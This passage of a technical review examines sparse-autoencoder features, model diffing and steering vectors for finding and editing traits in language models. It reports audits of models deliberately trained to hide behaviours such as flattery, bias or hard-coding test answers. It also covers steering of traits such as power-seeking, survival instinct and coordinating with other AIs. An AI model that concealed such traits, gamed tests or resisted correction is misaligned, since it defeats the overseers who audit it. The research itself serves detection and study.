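Steering along $d_1$ with strength $\alpha$ then moves the activation only $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ along $v$. If the trait becomes visible after a movement of $\theta$, and the model becomes incoherent at strengths above $\alpha_{\max}$, a single feature can reveal the trait only if

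$$n \le \left(\frac{\alpha_{\max}}{\theta}\right)^2.$$

If the model tolerates a push four times as large as the trait needs, the test can find a trait made of up to 16 features. It would miss one made of 100, although steering with all 100 together would work. The ranking step could miss that trait too, because 100 small increases can easily rank below larger changes in format and style.

Averaging can also hide features that matter only in special situations, as in Courtis and Hu's ranking. A feature that rises by 10 on one prompt in 500 rises by only 0.02 on average. Scores based on a single token can also miss features that affect the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds features that a probe on the last token scores at zero because they are never active there, even though disabling them changes the output. In *Debugging misaligned completions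 with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing, two members of the OpenAI team, use attribution to choose features instead of comparing average activations.

Feature splitting can also leave a dictionary with no feature for the broader category (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). A dictionary could have features for flattering poets and for agreeing about politics, but none for sycophancy. The result also depends on chance, because SAEs trained in the same way learn different features (*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, 2026). Repeating the comparison with a second dictionary could therefore turn up something the first one missed.

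If training creates a new direction, an SAE trained on the original model may leave it in the reconstruction error. The OpenAI team expected little trouble from this because their fine-tuning was short, but they suggest that longer training may require crosscoders. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary for two models, so it can include features that only one of them has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures. However, crosscoders also learn sparse features, so they too could miss a thinly spread trait.

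Subtracting the two models' average activations on the same text avoids the need for a dictionary. The resulting vector includes small changes and new directions, and computing it doesn't require naming a trait. It has no description, but one can steer with it and observe the effects, or have another model interpret it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and colleagues found that an agent with access to such differences could infer what a model had been fine-tuned on much better than agents that could only prompt the model.

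### Features against simpler audits

Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well different tools uncover deliberately planted traits. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation, and not to admit it. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone.

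SAE features gave little benefit for any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It used a second language model to write many openings, which the target then continued as plain text. Two similar tools had the target write the user's messages or continue a reply that the tool had begun, and they reached 53% and 52%.

SAEs did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But with two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the SAE showed features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests by writing the expected answers into its code. But the agent did not work out what the features meant and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable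 agent might have made better use of the same evidence.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between models from their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model described the differences in each pair of answers and grouped them into general statements. In the second, the researchers ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that were active more often on one model's text. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the SAE's findings were more superficial. For an emergently misaligned version of Qwen2.5 7B, the first method found advice that was "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". One SAE finding was that the model used more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful acts. Only the first method detected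 that the misaligned model's answers were about a seventh as long.

Neither method discovered that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers. The model's activations might have revealed it, but Kempf and colleagues used only the text.

Neither study tests the method that worked for emergent misalignment. Sheshadri and colleagues examined each model's features but didn't compare them with the original's, and Kempf and colleagues compared two models without examining their internals. A fair test would give the same investigator the original model and one with a planted trait, and measure how well each of three kinds of evidence helps to find the trait: the features that changed, the dense difference in activations, and a plain-language summary of how the answers differ.

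## When does editing a few parts work better than steering the whole direction?

To reduce side effects, an engineer can make a trait vector sparse before steering with it, keeping the units that matter for the trait and setting the rest to zero. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a direction built from a few features selective for a behaviour should be less entangled with other attributes than a dense difference of averages. But a sparse edit can miss parts of the trait, and it has to change each remaining unit more to get the same effect. Other units or later layers may also compensate for a change to only a few units.

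Which consideration matters more depends on how concentrated the trait's causes are. Suppose an edit can push 100 units and needs to raise a trait score by 10 points. Pushing a unit by 1 adds one point if that unit affects the trait. The table shows the disturbance to everything else the model does, calculated as the sum of the squared pushes.

| | Push all 100 units equally | Push only 10 units |
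|---|---|---|
| All 100 units affect the trait | 1 | 10 |
| Only those 10 units affect the trait | 100 | 10 |

Sparse editing does a tenth of the damage if the trait depends on ten units, and ten times the damage if it depends on all of them. In general, if unit $i$ adds $g_i$ points per unit of push, the least disturbing way to gain $T$ points is

$$\delta_i = \frac{T\,g_i}{\sum_j g_j^2}.$$

Units with no effect on the trait then get no push, but units with a small effect still get a small one. Setting those small pushes to zero is only worthwhile if the units matter a lot for something else. A persona vector doesn't follow this formula, because its entries record how much each coordinate differs between two sets of answers, not how much the coordinate affects the trait.

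### Why the effects of many edits don't add up

The formula assumes that the effects of separate pushes add up. For small pushes they do. For larger ones, the trait score $f$ needs a second-order term:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j.$$

Here $H_{ij}$ measures how much a push on unit $j$ changes the effect of a push on unit $i$. With $k$ units there are $k$ direct effects but $k(k-1)$ interaction terms. Suppose every $g_i$ is 1, every push is 0.1, and $H_{ij}$ is −0.02 when $i \neq j$ and 0 when $i = j$. Interactions then cancel about 1% of the direct effect for 10 units, 10% for 100 and half for 500. Beyond that, the approximation is no longer reliable.

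Interactions only build up like this if most have the same sign, since random signs would largely cancel. Normalisation is one reason to expect a consistent sign. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it. If steering adds a vector at right angles to the stream and $a$ times as long, the rescaled stream moves only $a/\sqrt{1+a^2}$ along that vector. This is 0.71 for $a = 1$ and 0.89 for $a = 2$, so doubling the vector's length here increases the effect by only about a quarter.

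If the engineer adds units but weakens each push to keep the direct effect the same, the interactions between different units stay about the same size, so using more units does not cause the problem by itself. The terms for each unit's interaction with itself, $H_{ii}$, shrink. Pushing many units gently also avoids the saturation that can occur when a few units are pushed hard.

Adding features can also lower the total effect. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that some single SAE features steered better alone than together with all the other selected features, and attributes this to neglected interactions. But some of the extra features may push the wrong way, which would lower the total without any interaction. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) offers a way to distinguish these explanations.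 It keeps random subsets of the active features, finds the best prediction of the model's behaviour from a sum of single-feature effects, and measures the share of the variation this prediction doesn't explain. That share is zero if the effects add perfectly, even when some of them are negative.

### Learning a mask along with the direction

The refusal studies described earlier first extracted a vector and then removed coordinates from it. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, train the vector and the choice of coordinates together. Their method, CAS-BiPO, extends an earlier one called BiPO, which learns a steering vector from pairs of answers, one with the target behaviour ($r^+$) and one without ($r^-$). The vector added to the stream is

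$$\delta = \alpha\,(m \odot v),$$

where $v$ is a direction and $m$ is a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(s\beta\,[\Delta^+(s\delta) - \Delta^-(s\delta)]\big) + s\,\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\Delta^{\pm}$ is how much steering changes the log-probability of each answer. The sign $s$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, so that adding the vector strengthens the behaviour and subtracting the vector weakens it. After training, a threshold turns the mask into zeros and ones.

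A judge scored the steered answers from 1 to 4 for the target behaviour. The masked column covers three versions of the method, with targets of keeping 30%, 20% and 10% of coordinates.

| Behaviour | Model | Dense vector | Masked vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Llama 2 7B | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination | Llama 2 7B | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking | Mistral 7B | 3.98 | 3.96 |

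The masked vectors suppressed wealth-seeking more than the dense vector did, lowering the score to between 1.12 and 1.14 rather than 1.40. Doan and colleagues conclude that 10 to 30% of the coordinates give 97 to 100% of the dense vector's effect.

The masks were less sparse than this suggests. For power-seeking, all three versions kept about a third of the coordinates, whatever the target. For hallucination and a fourth behaviour, resisting jailbreaks, the masks kept 43 to 45%. This may be because the penalty, as written, is multiplied by the random sign $s$, so it rewards a sparse mask half the time and a dense one the other half, and the two effects cancel on average.

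Keeping a third of the coordinates is also a loose restriction. By the Gaussian calculation, the largest third of a random direction's coordinates hold about 81% of its squared length. A vector trained within a random third of the coordinates might do nearly as well, so it is needed as a control.

Doan and colleagues compare their mask with a random set of coordinates, but their measure favours the mask. They steered at layer 15 and recorded how much each coordinate had changed at layer 16. The masked coordinates made up 27% of the total in this test and accounted for 94% of the change. A random set of the same size accounted for 51%. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so whatever they added at layer 15 is still there at layer 16, and any mask would show large changes in its own coordinates. Their evaluation covers only the target behaviours, so we can't tell from it whether the mask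 reduces side effects.

### Three ways to steer with SAE features

A mask over coordinates depends on the axes of the stream, so several teams select SAE features instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) edit the features directly in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*. Their method, SRE, compares pairs of prompts with and without a desired attribute. It strengthens features active only on the prompts with the attribute and zeroes those active only on the prompts without it. The SAE's decoder then turns the edited features back into an activation.

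SRE was tested on Gemma 2 2B with 200 prompts for each of three attributes. It was compared with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a dense vector much like a persona vector, computed as the difference between average activations.

| | No steering | CAA | SRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Fairness score | 0.825 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Truthfulness score | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
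| Grammar errors per 100 tokens | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

SRE beats CAA only slightly on the target attributes, by two prompts out of 200 for refusal. The difference in grammar is larger, since SRE adds less than half as many errors. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a sparse edit had at least as strong an effect with less damage, but we can learn little about other traits from a count of grammar errors. SRE's selection rule is also fragile. It drops a feature that is active on every prompt with the attribute if that feature is also active on even one prompt without it, so adding examples can remove useful features.

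SAE-denoised concept vectors, from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use features only to clean up a dense vector. The method keeps the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the trait, sets the others to zero, and rebuilds each activation, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back in. For a difference of averages, this amounts to

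$$v' = v - \sum_{j \notin \text{top } k} \Delta f_j\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a feature's direction and $\Delta f_j$ the difference in its activation. The new vector is the old one without the features that differ least.

The table gives the success rate in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning the rise in the share of 50 answers that went the desired way.

| Trait | Original vector | Denoised, range over four values of $k$ |
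|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 16% | 20–26% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 10–18% |
| Refusal | 34% | 26–32% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 18–22% |
| Preference for short-term rewards | 2% | 4–10% |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38% | 36–46% |

Zhao and colleagues compare the original with the best of four values of $k$ for each trait. This favours their method, because the best of four noisy results tends to look good. Averaged over all four values, denoising raised the success rate from 19.7% to 21.8%, or about one more success per 50 answers. When they denoised the direction of a linear probe instead, the average fell from 17.3% to 14.1%. The vectors are also not very sparse, since $k$ ranged from 1,000 to 10,000. Denoising improved the results for sycophancy at every $k$ but worsened them for refusal at every $k$. The sycophancy result fits the earlier finding that a sycophancy direction can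 include the format of the questions.

An older method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), addresses a different problem, which Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) noticed in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*: strengthening a feature often increases something other than the feature itself. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which usually come after the month.

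They therefore measured what steering vectors do. They steered with 50,000 different vectors, had the model write text, and recorded which features were more active in that text. From these data they fitted a linear map $M$ that predicts the effects of any vector, plus a constant $b$ for the effects that vectors have in common. To target feature $j$, they used

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}.$$

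The first part pushes towards the target, and the second removes the common side effects. On nine topics and moods, such as weddings, London and anger, the researchers multiplied a score for the target by a score for coherence. At the best strength for each method, the average was 0.36 for SAE-TS, 0.22 for the dense difference of averages and 0.13 for the direction of a single SAE feature. SAE-TS scored clearly higher than the others on seven of the nine. But its vectors are dense, and the researchers chose them by their measured effect on features, so the result is better evidence for using features to measure side effects than for steering with few of them. *YaPO* (2026) trains a steering vector on preference pairs, as BiPO does, but in the space of SAE features.

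### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

These results are hard to compare because each team chose its own tasks and scores. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested many methods on the same 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts come from descriptions of SAE features, and most are topics or kinds of text rather than traits. A judge gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero. The detection score is the AUROC for recognising text that contains the concept.

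| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to do both | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature matched by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Steering with a single SAE feature worked less well than steering with the dense difference of averages, and both were far behind prompting. Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The SAE features also had an advantage because each concept came from the description of a feature, whereas a trait such as sycophancy may have no feature of its own.

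Choosing the feature that best detected a concept improved detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but didn't improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but also among the worst steering vectors. As with the neurons described earlier, a feature that predicts a trait may not cause it, because detection depends on what activates the feature, while steering depends on what later layers do with its direction.

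Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored each feature's input and output roles. They multiplied the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to list the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature while the model read a neutral phrase and measured how much more likely a token on the list became.

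Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2, features with high input scores were usually in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were usually in the last third. One early feature was active on the word "primary", and steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come before. A late feature for hair had an input score of zero, but steering with it at the right strength made the model mention hair in fluent sentences. The output score suits concepts that have their own vocabulary. A feature for sycophancy might score low because it promotes no particular word, even if it would steer well.

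Features that are easier to interpret are only slightly better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked the SAEs by how well a language model could describe their features and by how well those features steered. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When they steered with only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved but the correlation disappeared.

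### Why the top of a ranking is not the best set

Another problem is that adding more features doesn't always improve steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied four common ways of ranking features, such as by the difference in average activation. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B towards positive sentiment, less toxic text, and one side of a conflict between the prompt and the model's own knowledge. As they increased the number of top-ranked features from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly, then levelled off or fell.

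They also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the top 100 features. With 32 attempts, a few would probably do better by chance, so this is weak evidence that better sets are easy to find. But it shows that the order of features within this range means little.

Liu and colleagues suspect that when one concept is split into two features (feature splitting), one may rank low because it is active less often, even though both push the model the same way. Their method therefore adds features whose directions are close to those of top-ranked ones, giving less weight to the more distant neighbours. When features were ranked by the difference in average activation, this raised success at reducing toxicity in Llama 2 from 80.8% to 85.3%. Most other gains were one or two percentage points.

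Sparse features compared better with dense vectors in this study than in AxBench. In Llama 2, a dense vector computed as a difference of averages raised success on the sentiment task from 38% to 45%, while the best set of features reached 67% with slightly less fluent text. But on the knowledge task in Gemma 2, the dense vector (60.3%) did as well as any set of features. Much of the difference from AxBench may come from using many features at once instead of one.

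Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, also found that a feature's neighbours matter. For each of 75 to 300 features related to refusal, they found the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with the feature's neighbour density, its average cosine with the 50 nearest directions in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions needed less strength. The rank correlation was −0.546 in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, so density accounted for about 30% of the variation in ranks. The correlation was weaker in most other settings. It was about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and vanished in the deepest layer they tested in Gemma 2 2B. Density also predicts only how features rank by the strength they need, not the strength itself.

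Khan and colleagues explain the pattern by overlap between directions. If two directions have a cosine of $c$, a push of $\alpha$ along one is also a push of $c\alpha$ along the other. When neighbouring directions promote the same behaviour, a small push is enough because they all contribute. But if some of them affect other behaviours, the push also has side effects. The features that need the smallest push could therefore be the least specific, a possibility they leave for future work.

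Even a well-chosen feature may not have the same effect in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) finds that a single feature's effects on the output usually span several directions. A fixed vector may therefore be too simple for operations that depend on context, such as copying a word from the prompt.

### Does better selection close the gap?

Arad and colleagues returned to AxBench and left out features with low output scores. The table compares their results with the original ones for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

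| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, original AxBench result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature, repeated without a filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE feature, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Difference of averages | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With the filter, SAE features did better than the dense difference of averages and came close to fine-tuning. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement was there without the filter, so that part must come from other differences between the two experiments. The filter also removes concepts that have no good feature, while the scores of the other methods include every concept. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that one can find a good feature for any given concept.

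*From Input to Output* (2026) allows for this by measuring the steering score at every level of coverage (the share of concepts kept). Its method selects features using descriptions of both what activates them and what they do to the output. In Gemma 2 2B, this did 23% better than no filter and 30% better than the output-score filter, which implies that filtering by output score was slightly worse than not filtering. That filter's benefit evidently depends on the model and the test.

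Inaccurate feature descriptions may have been part of the problem in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features in Gemma 2 9B using Stack Exchange posts, which users tag with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to the tags those features predicted best and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made little difference, so accurate labels seem to have mattered more. However, this test again covers only concepts for which the SAE has a good feature.

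They also found that SAEs with more active features per token steered about as well as sparser ones. This conflicts somewhat with Wang and colleagues, who found the link between interpretability and steering mainly in the sparsest SAEs. Either way, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", and a developer who can prompt the model instead has little reason to use it.

### Testing what an edit leaves alone

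The main argument for sparse edits is that they have fewer side effects, but most of these studies measured only the target and the quality of the text. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, propose three tests of specificity:

- **General ability:** the model's text stays fluent, and its scores for knowledge and mathematics don't fall.
- **Related behaviour:** behaviours close to the target stay the same.
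- **Robustness:** those related behaviours also hold up on unusual or hostile prompts.

They applied the tests to over-refusal, a chat model's tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models with five kinds of dense vector, each trained to preserve the related behaviour of refusing harmful requests. In Llama 8B, the best method raised the share of harmless requests answered on a hard benchmark from 43% to 100%. The model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by one point, and its safety on harmful requests fell by three.

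The first test can catch failures that don't show up in the target score. In Qwen 7B, one method made the model slightly more willing to answer harmless requests similar to the training examples, but lowered its MMLU score by 29 points and made its text far less fluent. Passing the first two tests wasn't enough either, because steering against over-refusal generally made the models less safe on adversarial prompts, even when training had explicitly protected refusals of harmful requests.

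Goyal and Daumé left out SAE steering because earlier results were mixed, so their study does not show whether sparse edits are more specific. For sycophancy, the related behaviours could include warmth and willingness to admit real mistakes. A robustness test could check whether these behaviours persist in long conversations or when the user is rude.

A fair comparison would also need edits of equal strength. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares methods when each shifts the model's output distribution by the same amount. For traits, one could adjust the edits until they all give the same trait score, then run the three tests.

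The results in earlier sections rarely compare methods at equal strength, and DPN-LE and NPTI, for example, differed in this respect. Steering three attention heads usually matched or beat steering the residual stream at the same minimum level of coherence, which is better evidence for selective editing. However, sparsified refusal vectors disturbed Gemma more than the full vector did, and this counts against it.
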